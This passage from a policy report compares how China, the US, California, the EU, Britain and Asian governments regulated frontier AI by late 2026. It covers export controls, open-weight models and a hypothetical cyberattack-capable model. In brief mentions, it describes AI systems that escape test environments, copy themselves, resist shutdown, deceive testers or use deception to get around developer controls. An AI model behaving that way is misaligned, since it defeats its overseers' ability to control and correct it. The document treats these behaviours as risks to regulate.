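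Cai wanted the Global South to have a part in AI governance. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued instead that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards an effective system. The Chinese government's position is between the two. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" while repeating that the United Nations should be at the centre.

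Experts disagree about how much Beijing cares about Bessent's main subject, terrorists and criminals with powerful models. Sheehan suspects that Chinese leaders fear the United States much more than foreign terrorists, though he calls this idea "half-baked". Gewirtz thinks the party plans for catastrophe more than almost any other government, and that it has worried less about AI and biological weapons only because it doubted what AI could do. If he is right, Chinese interest in the subject should grow as models improve.

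### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. The bargain appeals because each government would get something it badly wants. Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance.

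Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject the bargain, although they disagree about much else. One problem is that the United States could count the chips it delivered but not take them back, while China could quietly stop testing its models a year later. The chips would also let Chinese companies train more capable models, which would need better safeguards to remain as safe as before. And if careful testing protects Chinese hospitals and banks too, Beijing has reason to do it without receiving chips in return.

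The strongest argument for the bargain is that it may be the only way to get commitments that require sacrifice. China has little reason to accept limits on its best models while the United States is trying to keep those models inferior. But this argument holds only if outsiders can check the promises, for example by sending foreign inspectors to large computing centres, and none of the Chinese proposals described here offers such checks.

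The chips on offer in 2026 were also a weak incentive. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, was the best chip that China could buy under licence, and Bessent said there had been few orders. Gewirtz notes that Chinese regulators had forbidden some purchases because they feared depending on the United States. Probably only the newest chips, or permission to rent them in other countries, would tempt Beijing, but on 16 November Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but Xi still met Trump three days later and called for cooperation on AI risks. Beijing evidently no longer requires concessions on chips before it will talk about safety, though it may require them before it makes promises.

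### Why China publishes its best models

Bessent wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, after which no government can control who uses them. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless advise Washington not to press China on open models, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its companies. They prefer joint research on making open models harder to misuse, which is an unsolved technical problem.

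Beijing has several reasons to favor open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says they support China's own chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says they also win goodwill and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Publishing a good model also attracts investors and staff to the company that made it.

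The shortage of chips is another reason for Chinese companies to release open models. A company may not have enough chips to serve millions of users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines. American chip controls may therefore encourage the open releases that worry American officials. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argues instead that tighter controls are the best protection, because Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on American chips that it had smuggled in or used remotely. Tighter controls could plausibly have both effects, leaving Chinese companies with weaker models but more reason to give them away.

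Open models also help Chinese technology spread abroad, but they give China limited control over those who use it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expect the spread of Chinese models to change which countries' technology people rely on. But a Kenyan ministry that has downloaded one of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, can keep using it even if Alibaba or Beijing objects. The ministry still depends on China for the next version and has to accept any political bias in the weights. If it used the model through Alibaba's servers instead, it would be far more dependent, because the company could cut off its access within hours.

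Companies also have commercial doubts about openness. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports that Moonshot staff said the research team preferred open models, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Some Chinese developers may therefore stop publishing their best work for reasons unrelated to safety.

Official concern about the misuse of open models has grown more slowly than official enthusiasm for them. The 2025 edition of TC260's framework recognised the danger but proposed only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from open models, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found "unsatisfying". In a July 2026 speech, Xi both encouraged open source and warned about the pace of AI, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) points out. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may settle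 on "tiered governance" (分级管理), with stricter treatment for riskier models.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai voluntarily delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 as a precaution. Such a staged release is useful because a developer can still change or withdraw a model while it has the only copy. If testers find in the first week that the model readily writes ransomware, the developer can retrain it.

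Two weeks is enough to run standard tests and fix simple faults, but probably not enough to study how a model behaves over long tasks or how easily users can train its safeguards away. The delay also matters less than what would have happened after a bad result, because a developer that would publish after two weeks regardless has only postponed the risk. Z.ai did publish the weights, and no Chinese rule required it to delay or cancel the release.

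### The export controls of October 2026

China's government had meanwhile been considering compulsory limits. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that officials had met AI companies to discuss licences for exporting advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) describes options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

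On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The controls themselves may be approved by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters source cited by the Russian news site CNews.

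The main AI provisions, as described by Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, and Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, are as follows:

| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban on export | AI that is very good at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself; models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data; frontier agents for military, core government or critical infrastructure use |
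| Export licence | Weights, source code and designs of frontier models; tools that find and exploit software flaws; designs for AI chips and computing clusters |
| No restriction | Foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites, apps and other online services; technology that is already public |

A model counts as "frontier" if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

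The gap between the two tests comes from a design called "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a model at a time. One of Alibaba's models has about 2.4 trillion parameters, of which its name suggests that 95 billion are active at once. A common rule of thumb estimates the training computation:

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × units of training text

For an illustrative 30 trillion units of text, this gives 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵. That is well below the first threshold, but the model is well over the second. A developer could stay under the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

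The top-ten test's measures include safety performance and training efficiency, so a model could need a licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world. The licences are therefore not only about danger, which makes sense if their purpose is to keep valuable know-how in China. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of intellectual property.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson justified the controls on safety grounds, saying they would help keep AI under human control and prevent "non-state actors" from attacking critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That is almost exactly the danger Bessent wanted to discuss, and the ministry's statement gives some support to Gewirtz's view that Beijing would come to take it seriously.

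The ban fits this explanation much better than the licences do. In 2024, Chinese and foreign scientists included self-replication and autonomous cyberattack among their red lines, and the draft would make both relevant to a binding Chinese rule. But the scientists wanted no system anywhere to have these abilities. An export ban would stop a company from sending such a system abroad, but the company could still build and use it in China, and the system could escape from there through the internet.

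The effect on open models depends largely on how officials handle the "automatic" licences that the government has promised for exports involving open-source AI. If officials approve every application, the licences will record releases but not prevent dangerous ones. If they start to refuse some, Beijing will have a power over open models that it has never had. Colville considers this the central question. Concordia AI was fairly confident about the answer, describing the controls as "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its newsletter AI Safety in China on 29 October.

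The draft may make releases less careful in the short term. ChinaTalk notes that the draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. Companies rushing to publish are unlikely to delay a release by two weeks, as Z.ai did.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with what China has told developing countries. In 2023 China called for AI technology to be publicly available under open-source terms and condemned measures that disrupt the supply chain. Under strict licensing, those countries could still use the best Chinese models online but might no longer be able to download them. That restriction would reduce the risk of misuse, since a company can watch for attacks on its own servers and block the attackers, but it would make foreign users more dependent on Chinese companies.

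## How China's approach compared with those of other governments by late 2026

The threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations in China's draft export controls also appears in California's AI safety law and in a bill before the US Congress. A Chinese company would need a licence to send a model above the threshold abroad, while a Californian company with such a model has to publish how it manages catastrophic risks. The table compares the main systems.

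| | Risks that come first | Binding duties before release | Who tests, and with what access | Sanctions | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Political content in binding rules; cyberattack and loss of control in advisory ones | Security review and filing for public services | Developers test; the CAC reviews filings; CAICT tests volunteers | Refused filing, correction orders, punishment | UN, WAICO |
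| **US, federal** | Cyberattack, biological and chemical threats | None specific to frontier models | Government testers and outside auditors, by agreement | None specific to frontier models | Pax Silica, G7, direct talks |
| **California** | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime, loss of control | Published safety framework and model report | Developers, who must disclose any outside testing | Up to $1 million per violation | Not applicable |
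| **EU** | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Evaluation and reduction of risks | Developers or outside testers; the Commission can demand access | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | G7, UN |
| **UK** | Cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control | None specific to frontier models | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None specific to frontier models | AI summits, networks of institutes |
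| **Singapore** | Unreliable or misused AI, including agents | None specific to frontier models | National AI safety institute, by agreement | None specific to frontier models | Technical networks, ASEAN |
| **South Korea** | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Risk assessment for the largest models | Developers, who report to the science ministry | Up to 30 million won | AI summits, networks of institutes |
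| **India** | Misuse, bias, national security, loss of control | None specific to frontier models | National AI safety institute, by agreement | None specific to frontier models | AI summits, Global South groups |

Governments rarely declare a favourite forum, so the last column is a judgement based on where they host meetings and start initiatives.

### Promises in Washington, duties in California

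The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The main federal document on safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

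The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

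Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. Neither the Accord nor the pledge that Chinese companies first signed in December 2024 has a penalty for breaking it, but the American promises are more specific about outside audits and who in the company is responsible.

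An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with cyberattacks in particular. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval.

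CAISI, the US testing centre, has voluntary agreements with individual companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when CAISI still had its earlier name. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the June order will connect to CAISI's testing or operate separately.

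Even so, Washington has more power over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. Tanner and colleagues also report that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, America's partners wanted reassurance about their access to American frontier models. A company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can delay its products by other means.

The clearest legal duties are in California, where Senate Bill 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and any role outside testers played.

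The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can pass the reports to the federal government, which would help an American official use the incident channel with China. But an AI agent that escaped and stole valuable data without hurting anyone might not qualify, because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An AI model's use of deception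 to get around its developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, but the future of the state rules is uncertain. A December 2025 presidential order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, would originally have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a revised outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

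*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The European Union's power to intervene

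The EU's AI Act has the strongest binding rules on frontier models of any system in the table. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable abilities. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the conditions, or after the developer learns that it will.

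The developer must then evaluate the model and attack it to find weaknesses. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the developer may do this testing itself but must do it before the model first goes on the European market. Under *Article 55* of the Act, the developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its computers from theft or tampering.

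Under *Article 55*, a developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. A developer that does not follow the code must give the Commission another adequate explanation of how it meets its duties. This makes the European code more than a voluntary pledge, because a company that rejects it must still comply with the underlying law.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model through its public interface or source code, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

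The largest Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in training, below the threshold in California's law but twice the EU's. If its developer puts it on the European market, the EU's duties apply even if the weights are free to download, because the AI Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. The EU could thus require a Chinese developer to do more testing for loss of control than China does.

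Enforcement will be harder once a model's weights have been released. The Commission can fine the company and order it to stop distributing them, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe may also be difficult.

### Britain and three Asian governments

The UK has a leading government testing institute but no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute examines models before release when developers agree, and it can study open-weight models without their consent. When the institute and CAISI found that Kimi K3 lacked safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, they could publish the finding but not order Moonshot to fix the problem.

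In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the legal power, but most of the testing expertise is elsewhere. The EU comes closest to combining the two, since the Commission has legal powers and can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. By late 2026, the Commission had held those powers for only a few months.

South Korea chose a lighter version of the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which would probably hurt a frontier developer less than the bad publicity. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

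Singapore relies on guidance and technical cooperation. Its voluntary frameworks cover generative AI and, since January 2026, AI agents. It also brings together researchers from rival countries, as it did for the Singapore Consensus. Although Singapore is too small to dictate to the largest developers, it can help write the tests that others use.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks but propose no new law to deal with it. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should generally take priority over caution. As worded, that favours development at least as much as TC260's phrase "first priority".

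### A model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $10 billion has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. A month before release, its testers find that the model will help anyone who asks to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack in an hour, which normally takes a skilled hacker several days.

**China.** To offer the model to the Chinese public, the company must complete a security review and file with the CAC. The company would have trouble if the model answered ordinary requests for hacking advice, which China's emergency guideline treats as harmful content. But the published tests measure whether a model gives acceptable answers, so they might not reveal how skilled it is at hacking once a user gets past its refusals. No binding rule requires the company to measure that skill or report the results, though TC260's framework advises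 it to reduce the risk.

Publishing the model's weights would avoid most of the rules for public services. The draft export controls could require a licence for the release or forbid it, depending on how well the model carried out attacks by itself. China's Cybersecurity Law also bans supplying tools made specifically for breaking into networks, but a general-purpose model is not obviously such a tool.

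In the European Union, the company should already have notified the Commission, because the model's training compute alone puts it above the threshold. The company must document the finding, reduce the risk, and secure the model's weights against theft. Signatories to the code of practice must always assess four systemic risks, including offensive cyber capability, and promise not to proceed unless they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

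The company could respond by training the model to refuse such requests, giving the full version only to vetted security firms, and having outsiders try to break the safeguards. It doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model, but the Commission can intervene before or after the release if it thinks the safeguards are too weak.

In California, the company's duties depend on whether a person supervises the attack. If a criminal asks for the code, checks it and launches it, the attack has human supervision and probably falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If the model could break into a network and spread through it on its own, causing more than $1 billion in damage, the law would cover the risk. The company would then have to apply its published framework and summarise the assessment by the day of release.

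Most large developers' frameworks cover the risk of a model helping human hackers anyway, and a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. It is less clear whether the state could enforce a part of a framework that goes beyond the law's definition. The company would not have to file an incident report in either version of the case, because nothing has happened yet. At the federal level, it could ask the NSA whether the model is a covered frontier model and offer early access. If it had signed the Accord, it would also have promised to monitor the risk and fix the problem, but it would have no legal duty to do so.

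**United Kingdom.** The company has no duty to tell the AI Security Institute, but it would be sensible to ask the institute to test the model, since outside experts may find methods of attack that its own staff missed. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply a program or data while believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A company that released the model without safeguards, after its own tests had shown what criminals could do with it, might be taking a legal risk. However, Parliament wrote that offence with hacking tools in mind, and applying it to a general-purpose model would be difficult.

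None of the four governments has a rule in force that prohibits releasing a model with this ability. The EU gives officials the best chance of learning about the finding and acting on it. China has a stronger barrier before launch, but it is mainly designed to catch other problems. Under California's law, the public would eventually learn about the more autonomous version of the danger, and Britain would depend on the company's cooperation.

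### Content or catastrophe

China is often said to regulate content while the West regulates catastrophic risks, and this closely fits the comparison between China's national standard and California's law. The Chinese standard's list of 31 risks begins with subversion and omits loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes mass casualties but not offensive speech. No other government in the table requires a chatbot to protect a ruling party from criticism before it can go on sale. The nearest American equivalent, Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", applies only to models that federal agencies buy.

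The summary does not hold for the rest of the West. Neither US federal law nor any British statute aimed at frontier models regulates catastrophic AI risk. The EU regulates both kinds of danger. Its definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". This is almost as broad as *anquan*, although it protects citizens' rights where the Chinese standard protects the political system. EU transparency rules, including labels for AI-generated content, took effect in August 2026, more than three years after China's first rules on labelling synthetic media.

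The summary also leaves out China's advisory documents. The third edition of TC260's framework describes models that resist shutdown and deceive testers in more detail than California's law does. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings Institution discussion in which participants said that the international safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law, but most of this material is guidance, not law. A more accurate summary is that China enforces rules on content and publishes advice on catastrophic risks, while only some Western jurisdictions have binding rules on those risks.

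### Development first or safety first

Other governments also emphasize development, contrary to another common summary that China puts development first while others put safety first. TC260 calls development the "first priority", and most of Xi's offers at WAIC concerned access to technology. But the American order of June 2026 begins by praising the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and India prefers innovation to restraint. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months in 2026, although the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models stayed in place.

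In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), a Fudan University report prepared for WAIC, Yao Xu and his colleagues argue that the United States and other Western countries have moved from preventing risks towards competition and investment. They cite the change of emphasis at the Paris and New Delhi summits, and the British and US governments' decisions to remove "safety" from the names of their institutes. By contrast, they present China as developing AI and its safeguards together.

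Yao's evidence about priorities is good, but the institutes' new names are a poor guide to their work. Both kept testing frontier models, including for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and CAISI signed agreements with more companies. The comparison also depends on what counts as safety. China's compulsory review of public chatbots is stricter than anything in American federal law, but the EU and California require more than China does of a company training a model that might escape its control.

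All the governments in the table want growth, but they differ in what they would give up for safety. The EU accepts that it may keep a profitable model off its market. China accepts delays and costs to control political content, and may soon accept lost exports, but it has not yet imposed a similar burden to prevent loss of control over AI. The US federal government has mostly asked companies to decide for themselves, although its hold on Fable 5 shows that it will sometimes intervene.

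None of these governments has adopted a principle that safety and capability should grow at the same rate. Even in China, that principle, known as the AI-45° Law, remains one laboratory's proposal. Other governments have the weaker idea that precautions should increase with danger. California's legislators wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but that passage explains the law's purpose and does not create a duty. The EU applies the same idea by adding duties once a model crosses its threshold.

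Proportional precaution, like the thresholds in companies' own safety policies, lets officials judge one model and one danger at a time. But it gives developers little reason to invest in safety research until a model becomes dangerous.

### The summits of 2026

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. India used it to emphasise investment, development and access for poorer countries. China and the United States both endorsed its non-binding declaration. At the previous summit, in Paris in 2025, China signed the joint statement, but the United States and Britain refused. China is therefore not an outsider in this series, and its emphasis on access has become more common at these summits since 2023.

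Tanner and colleagues compare the meetings that followed in June and July. At the G7 summit in Évian, France invited executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral to lunch with the leaders. In one of its nine declarations, the G7 called for age-appropriate AI for children and action against AI-generated images of child abuse. The leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents, but in their texts they did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers.

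The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva had a much wider membership but less power. The American delegate, a White House adviser, stressed adoption, growth and liberty, while the European representative warned against a race to the bottom. A day later, the UN's telecommunications agency opened its AI for Good summit, where a new commission of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and executives met for the first time. Its priority was to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline.

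Pax Silica, the main American alternative to WAICO, has little to do with preventing AI accidents. The *Pax Silica Declaration* concentrates on reliable supply chains, though it also calls trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Pax Silica's June summit and published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, expresses a wish for an approach that promotes "entrepreneurship and innovation". Washington and Beijing both offer other countries technology and growth, the United States through a place in its supply chain and China through training and open models.

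Participants in the Brookings discussion of 23 July were unimpressed by both WAICO and Pax Silica. Some described WAICO as more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought Chinese companies had done more to build capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had by making promises. Several doubted Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan. Its first call for projects provided between $1 million and $50 million for each of three agreements. The participants also feared that the two initiatives together would divide the world into camps.

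These opinions are hard to weigh because the discussion was anonymous and Brookings receives money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The summary's claim that WAICO had few African participants is wrong, since ten of the 29 countries that had signed by then are in Africa. The criticism about commitments is fairer, because no public account of the treaty describes a duty to test models.

The participants also thought the Chinese government was treating AI like earlier information technologies, by spreading it through the economy and presenting China as an open partner, while Chinese companies talked about superintelligence much as American ones do. Some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only after seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. TC260's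 third edition, published in September, supports the second view.

Most participants expected little from the United Nations that autumn unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, but in direct talks rather than through the UN. The UN Global Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and its mandate provides for no sessions after that. WAICO has its own treaty and could outlast the Dialogue, which China says should lead.
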